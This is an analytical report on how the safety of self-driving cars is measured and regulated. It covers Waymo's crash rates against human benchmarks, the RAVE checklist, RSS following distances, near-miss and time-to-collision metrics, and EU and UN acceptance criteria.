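Front-to-rear collisions make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes, and in most of them the other vehicle probably ran into the Waymo. In an earlier and smaller set of two-vehicle front-to-rear collisions, Teoh and colleagues found that the Waymo was hit from behind in 13 and hit the vehicle in front in two. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviewed 78 crashes with an injury or a deployed airbag and found that many involved serious mistakes by other drivers. Waymo's own mistakes were almost always excessive caution, such as stopping on a freeway. A car that stops unexpectedly can still cause a crash, so it seems right to count these collisions whoever was at fault.

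### The insurance institute's count

Teoh and colleagues read the companies' descriptions of their crashes and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police if the car had no expensive sensors or well-known company name on it. This let them avoid estimating how many crashes people fail to report. They always counted a crash if an airbag deployed, but usually not if someone only complained of pain and then left the scene. At least two of the three researchers had to agree, and all three discussed the remaining cases.

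The study started with 1,692 reports filed between July 2021 and December 2024. Removing duplicates left 977 incidents, and excluding those on private property, those with a human driving and those that weren't crashes left 736. The researchers judged that a reasonable person would have reported 80 of these and might have reported another 79, and they counted both groups. Of these 159 crashes, 64 involved a Waymo with no driver.

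Over 50 million miles, Waymo's robotaxis had 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers in the same areas. This rate was 68% lower, with a 95% interval of 60% to 75%. It was 76% lower in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 3% higher, but Waymo had only two crashes there.

The researchers' rule depends on their own judgement, which is an obvious weakness. They checked it against signs of police involvement in the companies' reports, which appeared for 68% of the crashes they counted as reportable, 42% of the doubtful ones and 16% of the rest. The rule therefore tracks actual reporting fairly well. Including all the doubtful cases makes the result less favourable to Waymo.

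The study is a valuable check because it uses a different method from Waymo's and reaches a similar conclusion. But the two methods give very different crash rates for human drivers. In San Francisco, Waymo's benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while the institute's is 1.27. The institute used police reports without a correction and covered the whole urban area, including Oakland. Waymo raised the reported rate by almost half and weighted it towards the busy districts where its cars drive.

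The difference affects the results for cyclists most. The institute found that Waymo's rate of crashes with cyclists was 19% higher than the human rate, based on only three crashes. Waymo's later figures show 86% fewer injury crashes with cyclists than the human benchmark. Waymo's rate fell between the two counts, but the human benchmark also rose almost fivefold, from 0.05 to 0.24 crashes per million miles.

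Waymo's own San Francisco injury crash rate of 0.67 is 47% lower than the institute's 1.27. This comparison is very harsh on Waymo, because its count includes minor injuries that the police might never have heard about. It is reasonable to be confident that Waymo's cars crash less often than human drivers on these roads, but the exact percentage is uncertain.

### The RAVE checklist

Researchers have tried to agree on how to make these comparisons. In January 2024, a group from universities, insurers and self-driving companies met in Washington, and some of its members then wrote the fifteen recommendations in the Retrospective Automated Vehicle Evaluation (RAVE) checklist. Staff of Waymo, its then rival Cruise, the insurance institute and the reinsurer Swiss Re helped write it (Scanlon, Teoh and colleagues, 2024, *RAVE Checklist*).

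Five recommendations concern the quality of the analysis. Researchers should match the crash and mileage data for the two groups and, where the right assumption is unclear, choose one that understates the automated cars' safety. They should also quantify uncertainty, describe exactly which cars drove where and when, and be cautious about inferring anything about serious crashes from minor ones.

The last recommendation is to report crashes per mile rather than miles per crash. Suppose one company's cars average 1 million miles per crash where human drivers average 750,000, and another's average 500,000 where human drivers average 250,000. Both companies' cars travel 250,000 more miles per crash than human drivers, but the first company's have 25% fewer crashes per mile and the second's have 50% fewer. Miles per disengagement can mislead in the same way.

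Waymo says it designed its research to comply with the checklist, and its researchers published an assessment of their 2025 study against it. Teoh and colleagues cite the checklist as their reason for including doubtful crashes. It has also prompted work on an international standard, ISO/NP TS 25536, which was at a preliminary stage in December 2025. This is progress, but the two organisations that most clearly follow the checklist also helped write it.

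The checklist reflects agreement on good practice but not on a metric. It is not meant to prescribe data or methods, so two studies can both follow it and use human injury rates for San Francisco that differ fivefold. A common benchmark for each city, published by someone other than an operator, would do more to make results comparable. Scanlon and colleagues go part of the way by recommending that companies and regulators publish their benchmarks before the cars have driven many miles. Researchers could then criticise a benchmark before anyone knew whom it favoured.

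### Which human driver?

A company can make its robotaxis look much safer by choosing a benchmark with a high human crash rate. In a blog post, Cruise compared its first million driverless miles with 5.6 million miles by human ride-hail drivers in San Francisco, who were estimated to crash once every 15,414 miles. That is 65 crashes per million miles, 16 times the police-reported rate that the insurance institute found across Waymo's areas. Much of the difference presumably comes from unreported minor crashes. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) also criticises the estimate, because the researchers who produced it made some assumptions that raised the human crash rate and chose the higher of two possible figures.

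Waymo compares its cars with the average human driver, an average that includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Many would expect a robot to outperform a sober and attentive driver. The choice of benchmark matters most for deaths, because alcohol plays a part in 41% of fatal crashes, according to Kalra and Paddock. Excluding those crashes would reduce the expected number of fatal crashes over Waymo's mileage from about six to 3.5. Even if Waymo had only one, the difference would not be statistically significant.

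Waymo replies that the average driver is the right benchmark for measuring how its service changes safety on today's roads. It compares its software with an attentive, unimpaired driver in simulation, but says it can't easily do so with real crash rates because nobody records how many miles such drivers cover. Researchers have estimated a rate for a "model driver" from studies that film people driving, but *Exploring the Potential Safety Impact of Automated Driving Systems Using Naturalistic Data* (2026) still lists the choice of benchmark as an unsolved problem.

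The objection is weaker for injuries, since a careful driver would have to be in injury crashes less than a fifth as often as the average driver to match Waymo. Insurance data also suggest that newer cars do not explain the gap. In a study by Swiss Re and Waymo covering 25 million miles, Waymo had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers overall and 90% fewer than drivers of recent models.

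Robotaxis also drive many miles empty, which lowers their injury rate because an empty car has no occupants to injure. Of the 64 Waymo crashes that Teoh and colleagues counted, 31 involved an empty car. Waymo replies that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and that the reduction in airbag crashes is just as large. This is a good answer for crashes per mile, but empty miles also add to the total distance driven. If a robotaxi drives two miles for every mile a private car would have driven, an 82% reduction per mile becomes a 64% reduction per trip.

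### Company data and changing software

Waymo employees wrote most of these studies, and the company has an interest in the result. Waymo defends the studies on the grounds that the crash reports are compulsory, its main papers have passed peer review and anyone can download the data to repeat the analysis. Carol Flannagan of the University of Michigan, who helped to write the RAVE checklist, said in Waymo's June 2026 update that the company pays significant attention to making the comparison fair.

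The mileage is harder to check because Waymo supplies it voluntarily, and the insurance institute also had to rely on Waymo's figures. But Waymo would have to be overstating its mileage more than fivefold to account for the difference in injury crash rates, which is hard to believe for such a visible service. California's new monthly mileage reports should also allow a partial check.

Waymo also combines miles from many versions of its software, so a dangerous update could do considerable harm without noticeably changing the published crash rate. Suppose a company drives 200 million miles with 0.5 injury crashes per million, and then a faulty update raises the rate to 2 for the next 5 million. The overall rate rises only to 0.54. At Waymo's pace, driving those 5 million miles takes little more than a week.

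Waymo replies that studies of older technology, such as automatic braking, also combine versions and even manufacturers, and that dividing the miles by version would leave too few crashes to analyse. It reviews each new version separately before release. Waymo can reasonably use the combined total to measure the service's past effect, but not to show whether the current software is safe.

Crash rates over shorter periods are hard to interpret. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's crash rate fell from 1.75 per million miles in 2023 to 1.18 in 2024, but there were only 16 crashes in 2023, so the fall could be due to chance. Waymo's figures for December 2025 implied a total of three crashes with serious injuries or deaths. The total was still three in June 2026, after roughly 100 million more miles, although the earlier rate would have produced about two more. The lack of new ones could be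 due to better software, luck or police reports that had not yet arrived.

### Failures that averages hide

A robotaxi can be much safer than human drivers on average and still be dangerous in one situation. Suppose it had ten times the human injury crash rate near school buses, and one mile in a thousand was near a school bus. This would add about 0.04 to Waymo's rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, and the overall reduction in injury crashes compared with human drivers would be 81% instead of 82%.

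Waymo's cars have repeatedly passed stopped school buses illegally. The company issued a recall in December 2025 to fix the problem, but more incidents followed, according to The Verge Today's *Waymo 170 million miles safety crashes injuries* (2026). These violations don't affect the crash rate unless a car hits someone. The same article reports that a Waymo blocked an ambulance for about two minutes during a mass shooting in Austin in March 2026, which also doesn't appear in the crash statistics.

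In April and May 2026, 13 Waymos reportedly entered closed freeway construction zones in Arizona and California, according to AI Incident Database's *Waymo Driver*. Waymo's comparison with human drivers covers only surface streets, so it would exclude these incidents even if they had caused injuries. The company says it has driven too little on freeways for a statistical comparison and plans to report freeway driving separately.

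Every car in a fleet may share the same fault, whereas human mistakes vary from driver to driver. Waymo could still reply that people also pass school buses and block ambulances, and that a large reduction in injuries matters more than a few conspicuous mistakes. Breaking the results down by crash type helps, as the intersection figures show, but researchers can only use the categories that police reports record. Teoh and colleagues, whose results favour Waymo, say that a lower crash rate than human drivers does not by itself make a service "safe". Waymo also does not rely on crash rates alone, and bases its claim to be safe enough on its safety case. What regulators accept is a separate question.

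### Operators that cannot be compared

Crash rates can be meaningfully compared with those of human drivers for only one company, Waymo. Scanlon and colleagues, who work for Waymo, observed in December 2025 that very few operators had driven enough for statistical testing and that only Waymo had published enough data. NHTSA requires companies to report crashes but not miles driven.

Teoh and colleagues counted 41 possibly reportable crashes involving Cruise cars without a driver, compared with 64 for Waymo. Cruise may well have had the higher crash rate, since it stopped driverless operations in October 2023 and so had much less time to accumulate miles. But nobody outside the company can calculate the rate without its mileage. The same problem applies to Zoox, which had ten possibly reportable crashes, including those with a safety driver.

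*When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) ranks studies that adjust for exposure above plain incident reports as evidence, provided the benchmark suits the place and conditions. Most operators publish only enough data for plain incident reports. A company with a poor record has little reason to publish its mileage, so the published rates may come only from companies that expect to do well.

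Teoh and colleagues want NHTSA to require every operator to report its miles by month and place, and to state whether anyone was supervising the car. They also want the agency to record injuries on the scale that police use and to mark the main report for each crash. They read every description by hand, which will not be practical as fleets grow. In IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president, David Harkey, said the results show that these cars are safer than human drivers "on a limited scale", but that the current data are not good enough to monitor a large expansion.

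## Near misses, safe distances and rule violations

Nobody can judge a new system by its crash rate, because it has no record yet, and even Waymo took years of public service to build one. Engineers therefore want leading measures, which they can take before harm occurs, such as near misses, unsafe following distances and broken traffic rules. The standards bodies IEEE and SAE have defined many such measures but have not set the numbers that go into them. Some evidence suggests that leading measures predict crashes, but nearly all of it comes from human drivers.

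Near misses are attractive as a metric mainly because they are more common than crashes. *Estimating Crash Risk Using Naturalistic Driving Study Data* (Guo, 2010) counts 69 crashes and 761 near-crashes in the 100-Car study, in which researchers filmed American motorists in cars fitted with sensors. NHTSA gives a similar ratio of 10 to 15 near-crashes per crash. Measuring a rate to within 20% takes about 100 events, so counting near-crashes instead of crashes requires only about a tenth as much driving. This is useful only if near-crash rates rise and fall with crash rates.

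Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, doubt that they do, at least in the rare and difficult cases. They also reject counting miles, because demonstrating their target of one death per billion hours of driving would take tens of billions of miles. They propose instead to define careful driving mathematically and check that a car complies.

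### A formula for following distance

The three researchers worked at Mobileye, which develops driver-assistance and self-driving technology, and called their model Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). The model turns the legal duty of care into five rules. A car must not hit another from behind, cut in recklessly or insist on its right of way. It must take care where visibility is poor and avoid any accident it can avoid without causing another.

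The first rule requires a safe following distance. In the worst case that the model considers, the front car brakes hard while the rear car is still accelerating. The rear car takes a moment to respond, then brakes until it stops. The smallest gap that prevents a collision is

d = v₁ρ + ½aρ² + (v₁ + ρa)² ÷ 2b₁ − v₂² ÷ 2b₂,

or zero if the result is negative.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
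| v₁, v₂ | Speeds of the rear and front cars | 20 m/s each |
| ρ | Response time of the rear car | 0.5 s |
| a | The most the rear car may accelerate while responding | 2 m/s² |
| b₁ | The least the rear car will then brake | 4 or 6 m/s² |
| b₂ | The most the front car may brake | 8 m/s² |

The first two terms add up to the distance the rear car covers before it brakes, here 10.25 m. The third is its stopping distance from 21 m/s, the speed it has reached by then, and the last is the front car's stopping distance, 25 m. If the rear car brakes at 4 m/s², it needs 55.1 m to stop and the safe gap is 40.4 m. If it brakes at 6 m/s², it needs 36.75 m and the safe gap is 22 m.

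The other assumptions matter too:

| Assumptions | Safe gap if the rear car brakes at 4 m/s² | At 6 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| As in the example | 40.4 m | 22.0 m |
| Front car may brake at 10 m/s² | 45.4 m | 27.0 m |
| Response time of 1 second | 56.5 m | 36.3 m |

Two engineers can therefore agree on the formula and still disagree about whether a car is following too closely. A car that stays 30 m behind another at this speed is always too close under one braking assumption and never too close under the other. A company that chose its own values could cut the required gap by nearly half without changing how its cars drive.

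Under RSS, a car can be too close to the one in front without being at fault, for example when another driver cuts in. The model then requires a "proper response", in which the car limits its acceleration during the response time and afterwards brakes at b₁ or harder until the gap is safe again. Engineers could measure either how long a car spends too close or how often it fails to respond properly. The second measure seems fairer because it doesn't penalise a car for other people's driving.

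Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car that always responds properly will never hit the car in front, and *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) uses a computer-checked proof to confirm the result for driving in a lane. The result holds only if the front car brakes no harder than b₂. Raising b₂ covers more cases but requires larger gaps between cars. With no limit on b₂, the rear car would have to treat the car ahead as if it were standing still, and the gap in the example would grow to 65 m. Traffic could not flow normally, so Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to choose reasonable values.

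One set of values probably wouldn't be enough. According to *VLM-CASE* (2026), studies that fitted the values to real driving found that values matching average human behaviour can be too lax in bad conditions and too cautious in good ones. Regulators would need separate values for dry roads and ice, and a rule for deciding which apply.

### Standards without numbers

IEEE standard 2846, published in April 2022, covers the assumptions that models such as RSS make about other road users. For each driving scenario it includes, the standard lists the kinds of movement for which a developer must assume a limit. When a car follows another vehicle, for example, the developer must assume a maximum for how hard that vehicle will brake. In slides about the final draft, IEEE (2022) writes this limit as a symbol, with no number, and says that the standard sets no pass or fail criteria for a scenario.

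The slides identify only two such numbers in existing regulations. German rules allow a self-driving car to assume that vehicles ahead will brake at no more than 10 m/s², as in the second row of the table above. A United Nations regulation on automated lane keeping treats the car's own braking as an emergency manoeuvre when it exceeds 5 m/s².

The slides also describe IEEE 2846 as the only standard to offer "a framework for acceptable risk". That seems to overstate what it offers, because it has no acceptance criterion. According to *WG*, the IEEE working group's home page, the standard does not guarantee that a system is safe, and it leaves out errors of perception and prediction. A car that misjudges the gap ahead could therefore satisfy every assumption and still be too close to the vehicle in front.

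The working group has since published two additions, according to a status report by IEEE (2026). Guide 3321, published in April 2025, explains how developers can find suitable values. Amendment 2846a, published in May 2026, adds lane changes and more types of road user, according to IEEE. Eight companies have a vote in the group, including Waymo, Zoox, Aurora and Nvidia. Regulators occasionally attend as observers. The group is well placed to agree on which quantities matter, but the people Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wanted to set the values have no vote.

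*Dynamic Driving Task Assessment (DA) Metrics for Automated Driving Systems*, better known as J3237, is a recommended practice that SAE issued in August 2025. It defines metrics for how safely an automated vehicle drives, explains how to use each one and, where research exists, cites evidence that the metric is related to safety outcomes. Its scope excludes thresholds, assumed values and how to apply the metrics in practice. SAE expects that regulation, research or industry practice may eventually supply the values, but until then whoever uses a metric chooses them. *Dynamic Driving Task Assessment Scores* (2025) describes driving scores that a project at Arizona State University has already built on the metrics.

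SAE reasonably leaves the values open, since the right ones may change with operating conditions. But two companies can then both report a J3237 metric without their figures being comparable. They would have to publish the values they chose or, better, the recorded speeds and gaps, so that others could recalculate both results on the same assumptions.

### Scoring how far a rule is broken

A count of violations treats a gap one centimetre too short the same as a gap ten metres too short. A finer measure uses temporal logic, a formal language for rules about what must happen over time, such as "the gap is always at least 22 m" or "the car eventually stops". Software can check a recorded drive against such a rule and calculate the margin by which the drive meets or breaks it. This margin is called the robustness score, and it is positive if the drive meets the rule and negative if it breaks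 it.

For a rule with "always", the score is the margin at the worst moment. If the smallest gap on a drive was 24 m, the drive meets the 22 m rule with a score of +2 m. Under the 40.4 m rule, which differs only in the assumed braking, the same drive scores −16.4 m. For a rule with "eventually", the score is the margin at the best moment. If two conditions must both hold, the score is the smaller of their margins, and if either one is enough, the score is the larger.

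The calculation goes wrong when a rule combines different units. Suppose a car must always keep a 22 m gap and must also signal for at least 3 seconds before changing lanes. The overall score is the smaller margin, so the software has to compare metres with seconds:

| | Gap to spare | Signalling time to spare | Score with the gap in metres | Score with the gap in feet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car A | 2 m (6.6 ft) | 1.5 s | 1.5 | 1.5 |
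| Car B | 1 m (3.3 ft) | 4 s | 1 | 3.3 |

Car A scores better than Car B when distance is measured in metres but worse when it is measured in feet, even though the driving is the same. Chalupa, Henzinger and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Quantitative Monitoring of Signal First-Order Logic* that such scores have no direct physical meaning, and that the standard definition of robustness has the same flaw. They suggest dividing each quantity by its known operating range so that the units cancel. Somebody still has to choose the ranges, and a different choice could again reverse the order of the two cars.

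Another option is to score distance and timing separately. *Time-Robust Control for STL Specifications* (2021) distinguishes the usual "spatial" score from a score for timing. Engineers then have no automatic way to rank two cars when one is better on distance and the other on timing, but separate scores may reflect that trade-off more accurately than a combined one.

Lin, Li and Althoff (2022), in *Model Predictive Robustness of Signal Temporal Logic Predicates*, replace physical margins with probabilities. Their software simulates many ways a car might move over the next few moments and calculates how often it would keep obeying the rule, or keep breaking it. The software then rescales the result to between −1 and 1. This method avoids the clash of units and accounts for what the car can physically do. However, the score depends on the model that generates the possible movements, so two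 laboratories would need to use the same model as well as the same rule for their scores to be comparable.

A robustness score also ignores how long a violation lasts. A car that comes 3 m too close for a tenth of a second gets the same score as one that stays 3 m too close for an hour. The score measures how far the car is from the rule's limit, so it can predict crashes only if that limit is related to crash risk.

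### Time to collision

Time to collision, the best-known leading measure, does not depend on a rule about careful driving. For cars in the same lane, *hia-gat* (2026) defines it as the gap between two vehicles divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. If a car is 30 m behind another and gaining on it at 10 m/s, the time to collision is 3 seconds. At junctions, researchers often instead use post-encroachment time, the interval between one road user leaving a spot and another arriving there.

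Time to collision and the RSS distance can give very different assessments of the same situation. If one car follows 10 m behind another and both travel at a steady 20 m/s, the gap is not closing, so there is no time to collision, but under RSS they would be at least 12 m too close. The measures differ because time to collision assumes that neither car changes speed or direction, whereas RSS allows for the front car braking suddenly.

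Time to collision also leaves out how hard a collision is to avoid. A car closing at 10 m/s on an obstacle 20 m away has a time to collision of 2 seconds, as does one closing at 20 m/s on an obstacle 40 m away. The first can stop in time by braking at 2.5 m/s², but the second has to brake at 5 m/s². *Driving risk emerges from the required two-dimensional joint evasive acceleration* (2026) proposes measuring the smallest change in motion, in any direction, that would prevent the collision. The paper criticises time to collision as one-dimensional and notes that most safety benchmarks for autonomous driving still use it.

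Many researchers treat times below 1.5 seconds as dangerous, but *Simulating the Unseen* (2025) finds no consensus on the threshold except at very low values, and notes that many encounters below 1.5 seconds end safely. It describes such measures as reliable for ranking situations by severity but unreliable for estimating absolute risk. *HERMES* (2026) reports that small errors in a vehicle's position can change the result substantially, and cites a study in which performance worsened when the measure projected more than about 2 seconds ahead.

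### Near-crashes and crashes

The 100-Car study partly supports using near misses as a measure of crash risk. Guo found that crashes and near-crashes varied together closely across driver age groups, lighting and weather. The relationship was weaker across traffic levels, and the ratio of crashes to near-crashes also changed significantly with traffic. Two fleets that operate in different traffic could therefore have the same near-crash rate but different crash rates.

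The study also found that drivers braked, swerved or otherwise reacted in 95% of near-crashes but only 66% of crashes. In conflicts with a vehicle ahead, they reacted in all 377 near-crashes but only 5 of the 14 crashes. Part of this difference must be selection, since an analyst will hardly notice a near-crash in which nobody reacts. But it also suggests that many crashes happen because a driver never saw the danger, while in most near-crashes the driver did. *Internal validation of near-crashes in naturalistic driving studies* (Jonasson and Rootzén, 2014) used different statistics on the same data and also found a "severe discrepancy" between crashes and near-crashes in which a car hit, or nearly hit, the one ahead.

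The difference could matter even more for automated cars. A car whose software fails to detect a pedestrian will not brake, so a count of emergency manoeuvres would miss the failure. A measure based on the positions of all road users would be better, provided that those positions come from a source other than the faulty software.

More recent work is somewhat more favourable. *Re-evaluating the Use of Near-Crashes as Surrogates for Crashes* (2026) rates 2,000 near-crashes from a later American driving study by severity and compares them with crashes and ordinary driving. It concludes that near-crashes can inform models of high-severity and moderate-severity events, but leaves to future research the most extreme crashes, for which Waymo's record is also still too short.

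### Hard braking

The largest recent test, *From Lagging to Leading* (Li, Shahane and colleagues, 2026), compared hard braking by drivers who used Google's Android Auto with ten years of police-reported crashes on about 100,000 stretches of road in California and 66,000 in Virginia. The analysis adjusted for traffic volume, road type, ramps and number of lanes. Eighteen times as many stretches had some hard braking as had a reported crash.

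Roads with more hard braking had more crashes in both states. The relationship was statistically significant, but with 100,000 stretches of road, even a very weak relationship can be. It was much stronger in Virginia, where the coefficient on the logarithm of the hard-braking rate was 0.23, than in California, where it was 0.02. If the logarithm is natural, doubling the hard-braking rate goes with about 17% more crashes in Virginia and 1.4% more in California.

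At a busy merge between two freeways in the San Francisco Bay Area, the rate of hard braking was over 70 times the state's freeway average, and more than 80 crashes had occurred in ten years. Under the California coefficient, a hard-braking rate 70 times as high corresponds to only about 9% more crashes after accounting for ramps and other road features. Hard braking was high at a dangerous place, but most of the predicted danger there comes from features already shown on a map.

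The braking data came from recent months and the crashes from earlier years, so the study can detect only lasting differences between roads. It also compares roads, not drivers or fleets, and even a cautiously driven car would brake more often at that merge. The results support California's new hard-braking reports only indirectly, because those reports cover individual companies. A regulator could use the reports more confidently to find dangerous roads than dangerous software.

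### From near misses to a crash rate

Extreme value theory, a branch of statistics that estimates rare events from less extreme ones, can be used to estimate how many crashes to expect from near misses. *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* (2026) explains that counting near misses below a threshold doesn't show this. Researchers take the shortest time to collision in each near miss and keep only the most dangerous cases. They fit a curve to how quickly these become rarer as the time approaches zero, then extend the curve to zero, where the vehicles touch. The paper describes work by Anis and colleagues, who applied the theory to data from automated vehicles' sensors to estimate crash risk on main roads in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles.

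In *Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts Using Machine Learning-Based Microsimulation*, Liu, Prato and Markkula (2026) used simulated traffic conflicts to predict the number of crashes a year at five junctions in Leeds, then compared the predictions with police records for 2021 to 2023. They simulated five hours of traffic at each junction with a conventional rule-based model, and again with a machine-learning model trained on more than 1,000 hours of real traffic.

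The rule-based model produced no usable predictions, perhaps because the researchers had not calibrated it to the junctions. For the machine-learning model, the researchers first fitted a curve to each simulated hour and averaged the results. These predictions fell within the 95% confidence intervals for the real crash rates at all five junctions. When the researchers instead combined the five hours before fitting, the predictions fell within the intervals at three junctions.

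Five correct predictions out of five is limited evidence for the method. The police had recorded only 17 crashes at the five junctions in three years, so the intervals are very wide. At the quietest junction, any prediction from 0.01 to 1.86 crashes a year would have counted as correct. Guessing 1.5 crashes a year for every junction would also have scored five out of five, although picking that number takes hindsight. The method also scales up traffic from the morning rush hour as if every hour of the year were equally busy.

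The results depend heavily on the shape of the curve. At one junction, the curve for the combined data implied that the time to collision could never fall below about 0.2 seconds, so the predicted crash rate was zero, although the police had recorded two crashes there. *Simulating the Unseen* objects more generally that extreme value theory relies on assumptions about this shape that are hard to verify.

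Counting crashes in the simulation gave much less accurate results. At the junction with the most crashes, the machine-learning model's cars crashed at a rate of about 47,000 times a year, compared with 2.7 in reality. Liu and colleagues suggest this happened because the model's training data included many near misses but hardly any crashes. Developers who test automated cars against simulated traffic should probably be just as wary of simulated crash rates.

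None of these studies tests whether automated fleets with more near misses per mile also have more crashes per mile. Such a test would need crash rates from several operators, and only Waymo has published enough data to calculate its rate. Waymo could run a smaller test by checking whether near misses in its first months in each city predicted the later crash rate there. If it fixed the thresholds and published the predictions before the crashes occurred, nobody could adjust the measure afterwards to fit the result.

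## What regulators accept as safe enough for automated driving

Regulators have to decide whether to allow an automated car before it has a crash record, and nobody has yet shown that data on near misses can substitute for one. Most lawmakers therefore ask the manufacturer to argue that the car is at least as safe as a human driver. The European Union has published a figure of one death per ten million hours of operation, but only as an example in a footnote. The global rules that a United Nations forum adopted on 24 June 2026 set no overall number.

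### One death per ten million hours

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (European Commission, 2022) was the first law in the world for approving vehicles that operate without a driver. It covers vehicles that work in a predefined area or on a fixed route, and cars that park themselves. The manufacturer must show that the vehicle poses no "unreasonable risk", which the regulation defines as a higher overall risk to occupants and other road users than manual driving poses in comparable services and situations. A vehicle with the same overall risk as manual driving would therefore meet the requirement.

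Manufacturers choose their own acceptance criterion. They must take into account any available data on accidents, the performance of competent and careful drivers, and the state of the art. According to a footnote, 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation "could be considered", but manufacturers may use another metric if they can justify it.

The number is therefore not binding. Ciuffo, Dona and colleagues (2024) call the footnote "merely one example" in *Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426*, the guidance from the Commission's research centre. They would also accept deaths per kilometre or per trip, injury rates, collision rates or even a qualitative criterion.

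At an average speed of 25 mph, the EU figure of one death per ten million hours equals 0.4 deaths per 100 million miles. Zhao and colleagues used a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles for human driving in the US, which is 2.7 times higher. Because the EU figure is hourly, it allows more deaths per mile at lower average speeds. At 50 mph it allows only 0.2 deaths per 100 million miles, and at 10 mph it allows 1, which is hardly better than human driving.

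The footnote attributes the number to EU accident data on buses, coaches, trucks and cars, but gives no calculation. *Automated road transport safety demonstration* (Lanaud, 2022) reports French accident rates that contributed to the early drafting. These rates are per kilometre, because the French ministry considered a switch to hourly rates "too sensitive" while it lacked good data on average speeds. The table below converts them to hourly rates using assumed speeds.

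| Type of driving in France | Deaths per billion km | Assumed speed | Deaths per ten million hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motorways, all vehicles | 1.15 | 100 km/h | 1.2 |
| National roads, all vehicles | 5.71 | 70 km/h | 4.0 |
| Urban buses and coaches outside the Paris region | 39.6 | 20 km/h | 7.9 |

On these assumptions, the EU number is close to the death rate on French motorways but only an eighth of the rate for urban buses. To meet it, a driverless shuttle would have to be eight times safer than the bus it replaced, while a driverless lorry on a motorway would hardly have to improve on existing traffic. This is a good reason not to make one number binding on every kind of vehicle.

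Ciuffo and colleagues suggest comparing shuttles with buses, robotaxis with taxis and freight vehicles with trucks, in the area where each will operate. The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC) similarly asked, in its comments on the draft, for criteria based on recent accident data for the particular area and service. It warned against judging valet parking by decades-old national totals. But Ciuffo and colleagues admit that sufficiently detailed data may not exist, in which case manufacturers can use expert judgement instead.

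Nobody could drive a vehicle far enough before launch to show that it met the EU number. By the 3/T rule, that would take 30 million hours without a death, or 750 million miles at 25 mph. The EU allows at most 1,500 registrations a year for each type of driverless vehicle. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) lifted that cap only for valet parking. If 1,500 vehicles each ran for ten hours a day, they would need five and a half years to reach 30 million hours. Even Waymo has not driven far enough, since its 271 million miles amount to about 11 million hours at 25 mph.

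### Numbers for single manoeuvres

The EU regulation is much more precise about what a vehicle must do in particular situations. It supplies some of the values that IEEE and SAE left open in their standards:

| Situation | What the vehicle must do |
|---|---|
| A vehicle ahead brakes as hard as it can, and nobody has cut in | Avoid a collision |
| A pedestrian in plain view crosses at up to 5 km/h, or a cyclist at up to 15 km/h | Avoid a collision at speeds up to 60 km/h |
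| A pedestrian or cyclist crosses from behind an obstruction | Cut the speed at impact by at least 20 km/h |
| The vehicle turns across or into traffic that has priority | Leave enough time for that traffic to react for 1.5 seconds and brake at no more than 3 m/s² |

For a vehicle that cuts in, the required performance depends on the time to collision. The automated vehicle must avoid a crash if that time is longer than

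v ÷ 2b + ρ + τ/2,

where v is the closing speed, b is the braking rate, ρ is the 0.1 seconds the system takes to start braking and τ is the time the brakes take to reach full force. At a closing speed of 60 km/h, with braking at 6 m/s² and τ at 0.3 seconds, the limit is 1.64 seconds. If passengers are standing or not wearing seat belts, the regulation assumes braking at only 2.4 m/s², presumably so that they don't fall, and the limit rises to 3.63 seconds. A bus therefore has a lower standard to meet than a car in the same traffic.

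An authority can test these requirements on a track in days, and results from different manufacturers are comparable. Manufacturers may use different values, but they must document their assumptions and support them with data from vehicles in service.

Passing every test doesn't establish a vehicle's overall risk, because the vehicle will meet situations the tests don't cover. Ciuffo and colleagues describe three ways to estimate the remaining risk. A manufacturer can simulate many scenarios and weight the results by how often each scenario occurs, much as Dong and colleagues weight a classifier's errors. The manufacturer can also replay recordings of entire trips with the new software and count the simulated collisions. Or it can identify faults that are dangerous only in combination, measure how often each occurs on real roads and multiply the probabilities, as aircraft engineers do.

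All three estimates depend on assumptions that are hard to check, such as that the simulator is realistic and that the faults are independent. The regulation sets numerical requirements for what can be tested on a track, but leaves it to the manufacturer to argue that the overall risk is acceptable.

### The UN rules of June 2026

The World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, part of the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), adopted its automated driving rules as two texts because countries regulate cars in different ways. The UN Regulation is for type-approval countries, including EU members, where an authority must approve a vehicle before anyone sells it. The Global Technical Regulation is also open to countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles and the regulator acts afterwards if something is wrong.

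*UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems* (Connected Automated Driving, 2026) reports that the January draft's central standard requires a vehicle to be free of unreasonable risk and at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. This is stricter than the EU's definition, which compares the vehicle with manual driving in general.

The standard applies to a manufacturer's organisation as well as its vehicle. According to UN News (2026), the manufacturer needs an audited safety management system that covers the automated system from development to retirement. Its testing tools, including simulators, must meet credibility criteria. UNECE's *ADS* (2026), a summary of the technical regulation, lists the remaining duties: to test in simulation, on tracks and on real roads; to produce a comprehensive safety case; and to monitor and report once the vehicles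 are in use.

According to UNECE's *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the Japanese co-chair of the drafting group said in March that the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and in-service monitoring than on "strict test methods and pass/fail criteria". The law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) likewise contrasts the safety case with a single "bright-line" performance metric.

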